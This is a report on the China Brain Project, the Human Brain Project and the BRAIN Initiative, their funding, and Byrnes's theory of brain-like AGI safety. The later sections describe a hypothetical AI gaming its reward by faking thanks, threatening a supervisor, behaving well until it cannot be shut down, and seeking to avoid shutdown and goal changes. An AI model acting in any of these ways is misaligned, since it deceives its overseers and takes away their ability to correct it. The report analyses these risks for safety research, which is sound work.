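# Safety in the National Brain-Inspired AI and Brain Research Programs of China, the EU and the US

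## The national brain programs and what they build

The China Brain Project, the European Union's Human Brain Project and the US BRAIN Initiative are large public research programs whose main aims are to advance neuroscience and the treatment of brain disease. The European and American programs began in 2013. China approved its program in 2016 and opened the first big round of funding in 2021. All three also fund some work on computers and artificial intelligence (AI) that imitate nervous tissue.

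Some analysts see a safety problem in that smaller part. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that the Chinese work "raises the bar on AI safety". Other researchers expect the brain to be a source of safer designs, and still others doubt that copying it makes much difference either way. Judging between these views requires knowing what the programs fund, and their total budgets are a poor guide to that.

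The three programs' funding totals are roughly similar in size. In 2022 the journal *Science* reported 5 billion yuan ($746 million) for the China Brain Project under the five-year plan at the time, $2.4 billion in American grants through 2021, and €607 million for the Human Brain Project. University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* (2022) reproduces the report. The figures cover different periods and mixes of funding, so they can't be used to rank the programs.

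### Four kinds of work

"Brain research" in these programs covers four activities with different products and different risks.

The most detailed data that brain mapping produces is a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much mapping remains to be done. For years the only complete connectome of an animal was that of a roundworm with 302 neurons. A map of about 25,000 neurons in a fly's brain followed in 2020, and larger ones have come since. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, each with up to 50,000 connections. Coarser maps, which show how whole regions or populations of similar cells connect, are much easier to make. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* describes one current effort, an international consortium to map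 marmoset, macaque and human brains, chaired by the Shanghai neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo. A brain's wiring limits what it can compute but does not determine it, so nobody can work out an animal's behaviour from its connectome alone.

Brain simulation uses such maps, together with recordings of living tissue, to build a computer model whose activity resembles that of a brain. Most simulations are research tools, used for example to test a theory of how seizures spread or to try a treatment on a model of one patient's brain, called a digital twin. The most ambitious form is whole brain emulation, a model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Emulation of a human brain remains hypothetical.

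Brain-inspired AI is engineering, and Hannas, Chang and colleagues separate three senses of the term. In the loosest sense, all AI qualifies, since the artificial neural network took its name and basic idea from the brain. In the sense they call "weak", a system matches some human skill, such as picking out an object from its background, whether or not it works as the brain does. In the "strong" sense, researchers describe mathematically what neurons do and run that description on a computer. Only the strong sense is useful for asking whether brain-like designs bring new safety problems, so in this report "brain-inspired AI" means AI whose design copies some mechanism of the brain. Its hardware branch makes neuromorphic chips, which keep memory and computation in the same place, as nervous tissue does, and are active only when signals arrive.

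Brain-computer interfaces connect a brain to a machine. Electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull pick up the brain's electrical signals, and software turns them into commands. Some devices also send signals back. In March 2025, surgeons in Shanghai implanted a coin-sized device in a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident. According to Inside BCI (2026), a trade publication, he was playing Chinese chess and racing games by thought after two or three weeks of training.

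People confuse the four activities partly because they feed one another and all use AI as a tool. Laboratories use machine learning to label the hundreds of millions of microscope images needed to map a piece of cortex, and interfaces need it to decode noisy signals. Neither use is brain-inspired AI. A hospital implant may run entirely on conventional software, and a neuromorphic chip in a camera has no contact with a brain. A budget line for "AI and the brain" can therefore fund a better microscope, a medical device or a new kind of computer.

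### China

Brain science entered Chinese state planning before AI did. According to Hannas and Chang, the government's long-term science plan of 2006 listed brain science and cognition among its research priorities, while the first ministry notice to mention AI dates from July 2015. In March 2016 the government approved the 15-year China Brain Project. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan uses the word "brain" 27 times, and two of its eight areas of basic theory concern the brain. The first is "brain intelligent computing", which means machine perception, learning and memory modeled on the brain. The second is "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which means close cooperation between people and machines, including through brain-computer interfaces.

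Money for the brain project took longer. Planning and debate went on for five years after the approval, and the Ministry of Science and Technology opened the main call for proposals only in September 2021. That call, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), set aside 3.148 billion yuan of central government money for 59 research directions in five areas:

- the principles of cognition
- the causes and treatment of brain diseases that impair cognition
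- brain-inspired computing and brain-computer technology
- the development of the brain and mind in children and adolescents
- shared technical platforms

Chinese scientists describe the design as "one body, two wings". Lu explains in *China Brain Project* that the body is the study of how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are medicine and brain-inspired technology. AI is therefore one of two intended uses, and it shares one of five areas with interfaces. Most of the headings in the 2021 call are for biology and medicine, which does not fit a claim quoted by Hannas and Chang that the project "prioritized brain-inspired AI over other approaches". The claim may be true of the project's ambitions for computing, though not of the project as a whole. The headings are only a rough measure, because they do not show how much funding each area receives.

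China has a separate national project for AI in general. In the same year, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) planned to spend 534 million yuan on it, about a sixth of the sum for the brain call. Brain-inspired AI was not among the project's five main directions, although hybrid intelligence was. Most tasks in the AI project required applicants to find at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state, and companies were already paying for their own AI research, so the difference in state funding does not mean that Beijing cared six times as much about brains as about AI. It does show that the state put more of its own research money where the private sector had less reason to invest.

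The national calls also leave out much of China's spending on brain research and brain-inspired AI. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds individual scientists, has had nine grant categories for AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience since 2018, including neuromorphic chips and brain-like computing. Hannas and Chang counted 30 institutes that work mainly on brain-inspired AI, connectomes or interfaces. They also report that a "brain intelligence" innovation park in Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion in 2018 and was promised another $2.85 billion in 2020. Either figure is larger than the budget of the whole national project. Budgets for Chinese innovation parks may include buildings, land and business investment, so they are weak evidence of how much research takes place. They do mean that 5 billion yuan is a minimum for China's total spending.

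The brain project has since entered a second period. Its 2026 call opened in March under the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The call covers at least 32 research directions, and its projects must finish by December 2030, according to NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"* (2026). Brain-inspired computing now also has its own national project. In December 2025 the science ministry invited proposals for high-performance brain-inspired chips and the basic software to run them, according to NYU Shanghai's notice *Brain-inspired Computing High-Performance Chips and Core Software* (2025). This project is the clearest sign that the Chinese government still regards brain-inspired computing as a separate route to useful computers, and no longer just as a branch of brain science.

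China's headline plans for 2026 to 2030 have shifted their focus to brain-computer interfaces. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 put brain science and brain-inspired research fourth among seven frontier fields, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. Its successor treats brain-computer interfaces as a strategic industry on a par with quantum computing and nuclear fusion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Digital Brain* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, followed with its own plan in September 2026. According to Inside BCI, the six priority fields the academy named include AI and brain-computer interfaces but not brain-inspired computing, although the list is open-ended.

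At the laboratory level, AI and brain research are still mixed. The *开放课题申请书* (open project application form) of the state laboratory for brain cognition and brain-inspired intelligence in Shanghai (脑认知与类脑智能全国重点实验室) lists seven topics for joint projects with outside researchers in 2026. Two are AI topics: models or algorithms that draw on principles of the brain, and embodied intelligence, or AI that acts through a body such as a robot's. The other five are brain interfaces, methods for recording and altering neural activity, and the neural basis of time perception, of concepts and of reasoning.

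### The European Union

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. It was one of the EU's first two "flagships", ten-year projects meant to give Europe a lead in an emerging technology; the other was on graphene. More than 500 scientists and engineers took part, at over 100 universities and institutes in some 20 countries. Ulnicane (2020), who worked on the project's rules for military and other harmful uses, puts the EU's contribution at about €400 million in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*. The EU agreed to pay only part of the billion euros that politicians often cited for each flagship, and expected governments and industry to pay the rest. This probably explains why *Science* reported a higher figure, €607 million.

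At the launch, the European Commission, the EU's executive, promised that the project would create the world's largest experimental facility for building a detailed model of the brain, and that treatments for individual patients would follow. But the money came from the EU's information technology budget, and the project's organisation reflected this. Alongside divisions for brain simulation and medical informatics, it had divisions for neuromorphic computing and for neurorobotics, which connects models of the brain to real or virtual robots. Computing was thus a larger part of the European program's official purpose than of the American one's. Most of that computing served neuroscience, through databases, supercomputer time and software for handling brain images. EU rules also required the research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", a condition the American program does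 not have.

EBRAINS, which has outlasted the Human Brain Project, is a digital platform through which researchers share brain data, atlases, simulation tools and access to computers. It opened in 2019, while the project was still running. According to BioRN's *EBRAINS Germany established*, it joined the EU's list of planned long-term research facilities in 2021. The Commission then granted it €38 million for January 2024 to December 2026, which EBRAINS describes as support for neuroscience, brain medicine and brain-inspired technologies. That is less than €13 million a year, compared with roughly €40 million a year for the Human Brain Project.

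With that grant about to run out, the Commission opened a follow-on call in March 2026 worth up to €32 million, with a deadline in June. *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health and brain-inspired technology*, a summary in the grants directory reflecta, lists robotics among the fields that would benefit, but the concrete task it describes is to bring digital brain twins into clinical use. European public money still supports brain-inspired AI after the end of the flagship, but as one of several purposes of a much smaller service for researchers.

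### The United States

The BRAIN (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) Initiative began as an effort to build better instruments for recording and altering the activity of neurons. Its largest part belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, where ten institutes and centers manage it jointly. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, Congress funds NIH's part through a base sum within the ordinary budgets of those ten bodies and a supplement under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set a different amount for each year from 2017 to 2026.

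That second stream has made the budget unstable. The program's funding peaked at $680 million in 2023. In fiscal 2025, the scheduled Cures Act money for precision medicine and brain research together fell by $280 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The brain program received $91 million from the supplement that year on top of a base of $230 million, for a total of $321 million, less than half of the 2023 peak.

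Funding partly recovered in fiscal 2026, when Congress settled on $429 million, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Almost all of the increase came from the last scheduled Cures Act payment of $195 million, and only $4 million of the increase was new base funding, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*. There is no Cures Act payment from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, so if Congress only holds base funding level, the program loses about 45 percent of its money at once. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* describes a letter in which a group of 150 organisations asked for $468 million to prevent this.

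Little of the NIH money is aimed at AI, though the agency held a workshop in November 2024 on "NeuroAI", the overlap between neuroscience and AI, which 193 people attended in person and 1,749 online. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) covers neuromorphic chips, simulated brains and insect nervous systems as models for machines that make their own decisions. But the uses it describes are mostly medical, such as low-power chips for implants and devices that adjust to a patient's brain activity. Officials from the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy also attended and described their own interests, including cybersecurity and machines that keep learning in extreme conditions.

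The American programs that did set out to build brain-like machines came from defence and intelligence agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started SyNAPSE in 2008, five years before the BRAIN Initiative, to develop electronics that could eventually approach the scale of a mammal's brain. Its best-known result is IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip, which has a million artificial neurons. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does similar work for the intelligence services, put around $100 million into MICrONS, a program that began in 2016 and mapped brain tissue to look for principles that might improve machine learning. Teams recorded the activity of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, then sliced it and mapped its wiring. The map they published in April 2025 contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, and has so far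 been more useful to neuroscience than to AI.

Ulnicane contrasts the US with Europe on military involvement, since DARPA has also funded part of the BRAIN Initiative itself, with the open aim of developing neurotechnology for military use. The NIH budget alone would leave out most of the American work that matters for AI.

### How a spiking neuron works

Much of the brain-inspired AI in these programs uses spiking neural networks. The debate over whether such designs are really different starts with how a single unit behaves.

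A unit in an ordinary neural network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after replacing any negative total with zero. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, the output is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The unit itself keeps nothing from one calculation to the next, so if the same inputs arrive again, the output is 0.3 again.

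A spiking neuron has a running level of charge, which engineers call its potential. The simplest common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. At each time step the neuron loses a fixed share of its charge (the leak) and adds whatever input has just arrived (the integration). If the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out one brief pulse, the spike, and its potential drops back to zero. In symbols:

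V(t) = λ · V(t − 1) + I(t); if V(t) ≥ θ, the neuron fires and V returns to 0.

V is the potential, I is the weighted input, λ is the share of charge that remains after each step, and θ is the threshold. In an example with λ = 0.8 and θ = 1, the potential starts at zero and the input is a constant 0.3 per step.

| Step | Left over from the step before | Input | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
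| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | silent |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.54 | silent |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.3 | 0.732 | silent |
| 4 | 0.586 | 0.3 | 0.886 | silent |
| 5 | 0.708 | 0.3 | 1.008 | spike, back to 0 |

Over the five steps, the ordinary unit would have output 0.3 each time, while the spiking neuron fires only on the fifth. With a steady input of 0.6 it fires every second step. With 0.15 it never fires, because the leak keeps the potential below 0.75 however long the input lasts. The frequency of the spikes therefore reflects the strength of the input.

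The neuron's response also depends on when its inputs arrive, which cannot happen in the ordinary unit. Two inputs of 0.6 in consecutive steps bring the potential to 1.08, and the neuron fires. With one empty step between them, the potential reaches only 0.984, and the neuron does not fire.

Most spiking neurons are silent most of the time, so a chip that works only when a spike arrives can in principle save a great deal of energy. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in a survey of neuroscience and neuromorphic computing that the savings could reach orders of magnitude. Spikes also make networks harder to train. The standard training method calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the final error. A spike either happens or does not, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect, and the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the weight. Engineers get around this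 by treating the spike as a smooth curve during training, or by using local learning rules, in which each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. The classic rule, from the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when one neuron repeatedly helps to make the other fire. A network with local rules can keep learning while it is in use, without a separate training stage.

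### Alignment, oversight and what is in dispute

In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Oversight means people's ability to see what the system is doing and to correct or stop it.

A warehouse robot illustrates the difference between alignment and oversight. Its makers want it to clear boxes off the floor, and they train it by rewarding it whenever its camera shows an empty floor. If the robot learns to point its camera at the wall, it is misaligned, because it pursues the reward without doing the job. If the staff can notice this and switch the robot off, they have oversight. People need good oversight to be sure whether a system is aligned, and to survive the failure if it isn't.

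Whether brain-inspired AI raises problems of either sort that ordinary AI does not depends partly on the field's aims, which are disputed. Many of these aims are common to all AI laboratories, such as the goals of planning, imagination and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones that Hannas, Chang and colleagues list. But the Chinese plan of 2017 also aims for closer integration of human and machine intelligence, and some Chinese scientists hope that copying the brain will lead to general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. If those hopes are only researchers' usual optimism, the aims add little to the risks of AI in general. If the programs are a serious second route to general AI, safety methods that engineers developed for today's language models may not work for the systems that result.

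Another disagreement is about the designs themselves. A network that computes with the timing of spikes and keeps adjusting its own connections might be harder to inspect than an ordinary one, or the differences might vanish once engineers train it by ordinary methods. Engineers could also copy the brain's drives, such as hunger, curiosity and concern for others, which shape what people learn to want. An AI with similar drives might acquire human kindness or ambition, or motives unlike any person's.

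The Human Brain Project had a division for ethics and society, and participants in the NIH workshop called for ethical frameworks to develop in step with the technology. Research ethics, however, developed around patients, laboratory animals and personal data. It is much less clear whether any official in China, the EU or the US is responsible for assessing what a brain-inspired AI system might do once it works, and has the authority to act on the findings.

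## The view that brain-like AI poses its own alignment problem

The main proponent of this view is Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. He writes about brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI that would learn and make choices by the same principles as the human brain. Byrnes first published the argument in 2022 as a series of online posts, which he revised in January 2026. His overview of the revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), describes such an AI's source code as having a slot for a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so determines what a learning system comes to seek. Programmers could put anything in the slot, but Byrnes argues that the obvious choices would produce an AI that does not care whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows what to write instead.

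### The learning part and the steering part

The argument starts from Byrnes's theory in *Two subsystems* (2026), which divides the brain into a learning part, which has to learn its content, and a steering part, which does not. The learning part takes up more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume and includes the cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of our complex thinking. Evolution supplied its learning rules and general layout, but it starts with almost no knowledge, and its first outputs are close to random. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep inside the brain. It holds reflexes and innate drives such as hunger and pain, and it signals to the learning part how well things are going.

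Those signals would explain why animals with broadly similar learning machinery learn such different things. A squirrel's steering part rewards it for burying nuts, while a person's might reward winning other people's respect.

The steering part has to rely on crude cues. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, because such a shape is often a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have attached this reaction to the mouse's visual cortex. The cortex learns its categories from experience, so the genes can't specify in advance which cells will come to represent birds. The steering part therefore has its own simple visual system. Respect and debt are harder to explain, because people care about them a great deal but no simple detector could pick them out.

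The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals, explains Byrnes's solution in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. In his example, he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels shame. The shame comes largely from the steering part, which has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do.

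Laughter shows how this might work. A baby laughs when someone tickles it because an innate circuit detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the cortex and learns to predict the laugh, keeping the connections that improve its predictions and weakening the rest. As the child grows up, the assessor starts responding to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke about an awkward subject, even though the innate circuit does not learn about jokes. There may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought will be overall, and others predict tears, goosebumps or the urge to flee.

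Marblestone cites several findings that fit the theory. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits while the cortex repeats a general one. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre.

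The findings are good evidence that the steering regions are intricate and help control social behaviour, but much weaker evidence that all human values originate there or that Thought Assessors exist in the form Byrnes describes. Marblestone thinks a proper test would need very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

### How a reward goes wrong

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The form closest to his account of the brain is actor-critic learning, in which an actor proposes what to do and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. In his theory, the brain's actor proposes thoughts and plans, and its critic is the Thought Assessor that predicts reward.

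One round of learning goes as follows:

1. The system is in some situation, s. The critic estimates the total future reward to expect from there, V(s).
2. The actor chooses an action. The system receives a reward, r, and finds itself in a new situation, s′.
3. The critic estimates the future reward to expect from the new situation, V(s′).
4. The system calculates a prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
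5. The critic moves its estimate V(s) up or down in line with δ. The actor becomes more likely to repeat the action if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

δ measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. Marblestone notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely match δ, which is one reason many neuroscientists think brains learn in a similar way.

Suppose a company builds an office assistant on this plan. The programmers want it to help the staff, but helpfulness is hard to express in code, so they give it a reward of 1 for every message of thanks it receives. Each request takes two steps. The assistant starts work, for which it gets no reward, and then delivers the result, for which the person thanks it 80 percent of the time. Let γ be 0.9. Every estimate starts at zero, and the critic adjusts each one by half of δ. After many requests, the assistant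 happens on another option, opening an email account and sending itself a message of thanks.

| Event | Reward r | γV(s′) | V(s) before | δ | Effect on the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request: starts work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| First request: delivers, is thanked | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | delivering becomes more likely |
| Second request: starts work | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.45 | starting work becomes more likely |
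| Much later: thanks itself | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | +0.28 | faking becomes more likely |
| Next request: starts work | 0 | 0.72 | 0.86 | −0.14 | helping becomes less likely |

The first message of thanks raises the critic's estimate for "work under way" from 0 to 0.5. On the second request, starting work therefore produces a positive δ before anyone thanks the assistant again. The critic thus lets a system learn from rewards that arrive late. Over many requests, the estimate for "work under way" settles near 0.8, the average reward for delivering, and the estimate for "new request" settles near 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

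The fake message earns a full point at once, which is 0.28 more than the critic predicted. The critic raises its estimate for a new request to 0.86. Honest work now falls short of that estimate, so the actor learns to avoid it, even though the assistant does the work as well as before and people thank it just as often. If the faking continues, the estimate for a new request approaches 1 and starting honest work scores −0.28.

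Here the critic predicts the reward correctly, but the reward function does not match what the programmers wanted. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Byrnes calls this a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment fails when the critic's estimates do not match the reward function. For instance, if the marketing department happened to be unusually polite, the critic might rate marketing work too highly, at least until further experience corrected it.

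The programmers could block the email account, or replace the messages with a button that a supervisor presses when satisfied. Byrnes replies that a capable AI could then threaten the supervisor. An AI can obtain any visible sign of approval without earning it. He expects every reward function based only on visible behaviour to produce severe misalignment in a brain-like AGI. In his view, the reward would also have to depend on what the system is thinking.

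Songbirds are a natural example of a reward that depends on something internal. A young bird practises by comparing its own notes with its memory of an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches. Marblestone adds that these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The example makes it plausible that a learning system can be rewarded this way. But a remembered melody is far easier to compare with than a standard such as honesty, so the example gives little guidance on how to write a reward for honest motives.

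### Why testing might stop working

Engineers often run into faulty rewards. When they don't like what a trained system does, they switch it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and will keep working for a while, but he expects it to fail once a system can plan well enough in the real world.

A system that plans has a model of the world, so it can consider faking a message even if it has never done so. It can also predict that the programmers would stop it if they found out, and plan around that as it would any other obstacle. Byrnes compares this to bringing a packed lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The plan with the highest expected reward might be to behave well until nobody could switch the system off. Testing would then no longer reveal faults, and fixing the reward after a failure would come too late.

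This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals can have the same reasons to avoid shutdown, acquire money and influence, and prevent changes to their goals, because these help with almost any long-term aim. Byrnes doesn't think it is inevitable. It arises from preferences about the state of the world weeks, months or years ahead, and people combine these with other preferences, such as wanting to keep a promise whatever the outcome. A brain-like AGI might do the same. An AI with no long-term preferences would be safer, but Byrnes expects it would get little done and lose out to a product from a less cautious competitor.

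Continual learning makes testing even harder. Test results apply to a system that is released unchanged, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning after release, and its habits and aims could drift from those it had in the laboratory. Byrnes compares the programmers to parents, who have much more control over a child at home than over an adult who has lived for years in a distant city. He concludes that the reward function will shape the system's long-term aims more than its early training will, but that early training still matters, especially if the system can take irreversible steps before it has seen much of the world.

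Some researchers hope to solve the problem with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Byrnes supports this work as part of a safety plan but doubts it would be enough. Even if people could understand one of the system's learned concepts after careful study, there would be millions more, and they would keep changing. A company that paused its AI to re-examine them would fall behind one that did not.

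### Why a language model is a different case

Today's chatbots usually follow instructions sensibly, even though much of this might seem to apply to any AI. For example, they rarely delete a whole program when asked to remove its memory leaks. Byrnes accepts this and attributes it to how developers train them.

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, and in doing so learns to produce similar text. A model that has seen thousands of helpful answers can therefore give helpful answers without a separate motive to do so. Byrnes regards this as a strange process with no counterpart in biology. A person who watches thousands of card tricks learns what magicians do, but he performs tricks only if he has some reason to, and he may instead use what he has learned to expose the magician.

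A brain-like AGI would be in the same position as that person. It could learn from observation exactly what people mean by a helpful answer, and still give one only when the critic predicted some reward for doing so. More intelligence would help it understand what the programmers intended, but would not give it a reason to adopt their intention as its own goal.

Byrnes thinks that learning by imitation makes AI safer but keeps it from going far beyond what people already know how to do. In January 2026 he wrote that language models were nowhere near able, for example, to found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. If he is right, developers who want more capable AI will have to give up the training method that has kept chatbots fairly well behaved.

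### Competence without care

Byrnes thinks that an AI built by copying the brain would not, by default, have anything like human decency, because the parts of the brain that produce intelligence are mostly separate from those that produce concern for others.

He sorts the possible contents of an AI's steering part into three groups. The first contains whatever general intelligence needs, probably including curiosity and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people and language. The second contains the remaining human drives, including sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. The third contains drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

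Byrnes's main evidence that the second group is not necessary for intelligence is the example of high-functioning sociopaths. They can master language and science, carry out elaborate plans, and correctly say what other people would consider fair, without being moved by it. The example supports his point that competence does not require the usual social drives, but it doesn't show that competence is possible without any social drives. Byrnes himself thinks that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they take more interest in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

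Byrnes says an AI could not arrive at concern for others by reasoning alone, partly because of how reinforcement learning works. If programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero in every situation, it would play random moves forever, however good its learning method. He also cites Hume's law, the principle that no set of facts about how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. Philosophers disagree about Hume's law, so the MuZero example is the stronger argument, although MuZero is far simpler than the kind of AI in dispute.

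The order in which researchers make discoveries then matters. Byrnes expects them to copy the brain's learning algorithms first, because these bring publications, grants and products, and to add only the few drives that the algorithms need to work. For the rest, they would use whatever reward suits the task, such as the bank balance. This would go well until the system could borrow money or break into the bank's website. Researchers would leave sympathy for later, because nobody knows how the brain produces it and a system can work without it.

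Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur and neuroscience researcher whose picture of the brain is close to Byrnes's, draws the opposite conclusion. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that the cortex on its own has no goals and is as harmless as a map on a table, so people who copy only the cortex have little to fear. Byrnes agrees about the cortex but argues that a useful AI has to do things and needs a steering part to do them, so the safety of the cortex alone doesn't show that the complete system is safe.

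Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to prioritise the circuits behind human social instincts. They would need to find out which inputs trigger each circuit, what signals it sends, and how those signals combine with experience to produce moral feelings. He estimates that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward, but almost none that directly address how it decides what counts as a reward. He also calls for a field of reward function design in computer science, because reinforcement learning researchers have mostly studied how to maximise a given reward rather than which reward to give.

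### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes sees two possible routes to a safe system, which he describes in *Two paths forward*.

The first route, which he calls controlled AGI, is for designers to decide what the AI should try to do and build it to try to do that. The goal might be to follow a supervisor's wishes, or to invent a better solar cell without causing a disaster. Most existing AI safety proposals take this route. One method would be to teach the AI a concept such as "being helpful" from examples and then make that concept rewarding. But concepts become vague in unusual cases. People disagree, for example, about whether it is helpful to talk someone out of a false religious belief, and a powerful AI would meet many stranger cases. There is also no example in nature of a controlled general intelligence, so this route may be impossible.

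The second route is to give the AI human-like social instincts. The designers would copy the drives from which human kindness develops, weaken others such as spite and the lust for power, and rely on the AI to develop decent goals as many people do, rather than choosing its goals directly. Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about this route because it sometimes works in people. Experiments with artificial empathy have already begun, on a far smaller scale. Byrnes believes that the circuits for compassion and for pleasure in other people's misfortune are distinct enough to adjust independently, but that other good and bad impulses may be impossible to separate.

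Even a good copy would differ from a person. It would probably have no human body or childhood, its designers would have missed some of the circuitry, and it might simulate ten times as many neurons as a brain has. So nobody could predict its behaviour just from how people behave. The designers would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral motives, and no such theory exists.

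A good upbringing would not make up for instincts that a brain-like AI lacks. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, and some of those animals have later mauled someone. A more careful proposal, from a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, is to reverse-engineer the human social drives, install them in the AI and only then raise it among people. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, though he doubts that a human family is necessary.

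He recommends research on both routes, partly because they can be combined. Competition could undermine both. Companies would be tempted to loosen human supervision because it slows an AI down, and a generous AI might lose business to a ruthless one.

### Objections

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the idea that the cortex starts with almost no content, because they hold that evolution built specialised abilities into the mind. Others compare evolution to the early training of an AI model and think it gives the cortex useful knowledge from the start. If either group is right, engineers who copied the cortex in enough detail might also copy some social abilities or motives.

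The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav disagrees with Byrnes on other points. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), a report on a talk by Shenhav, lists among his "provocative claims" that the brain probably has a single objective, that it may not represent goals explicitly and that reinforcement learning "is probably over". Shenhav complains that existing models work for simple laboratory tasks but struggle with everyday behaviour, such as driving while talking to a child in the back seat. If brains don't represent goals explicitly, people inspecting an AI that copied them might not find clear goals there either.

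Byrnes has said that if his neuroscience is wrong, readers should throw out the rest of the series. He concedes more than he has to, because the example of the office assistant that learned to fake its thanks does not depend on any assumption about the hypothalamus. The same could happen in any capable system that plans and learns from reward. Only the prediction that a copied cortex would lack concern for others and the hope that human social instincts are simple enough to copy depend on the neuroscience.

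A second objection is that language models no longer learn only by imitation. After the first stage of training, developers reward them for solving mathematical and programming problems and for giving answers that people rate highly. Language models therefore also have reward functions, which can be wrong. Byrnes replies that their abilities still come overwhelmingly from imitation. That may change as developers make more use of rewards.

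If the proportions do change, Byrnes's warning will apply to more systems, but it will have less to do with the brain. He says the problem extends to reinforcement learning agents in general. His hypothetical AI differs from a language model in combining learning from reward, long-term planning and continual learning, and engineers could develop that combination without drawing on neuroscience.

The success of language models also makes it uncertain whether anyone will build the system that worries Byrnes. Marblestone says that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning or a separate model of the world, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. Later in 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't go far beyond human knowledge. Mathematics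 is a favourable case for them, though, because a computer can check a proof at once, while a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. Those models were also trained with rewards, so their progress is hard to attribute to imitation alone.

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could take more or less time. Brain-like AGI and language models may also merge. *Steering subsystems*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that developers may find it irresistible to add steering systems to language models, because this could rapidly improve their capabilities. One advantage, according to the essay, is that a steering system should be somewhat easier to align than the whole system it steers.

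### What applies to the national programs

Most of the brain-inspired AI in the Chinese, European and American programs is not brain-like in Byrnes's sense. His argument depends on how a system learns and what motivates it, not on whether its units send spikes. A neuromorphic chip that sorts camera images does not plan or seek reward, and neither does a digital twin of a patient's brain. Conversely, a brain-like AGI could run on ordinary computer chips.

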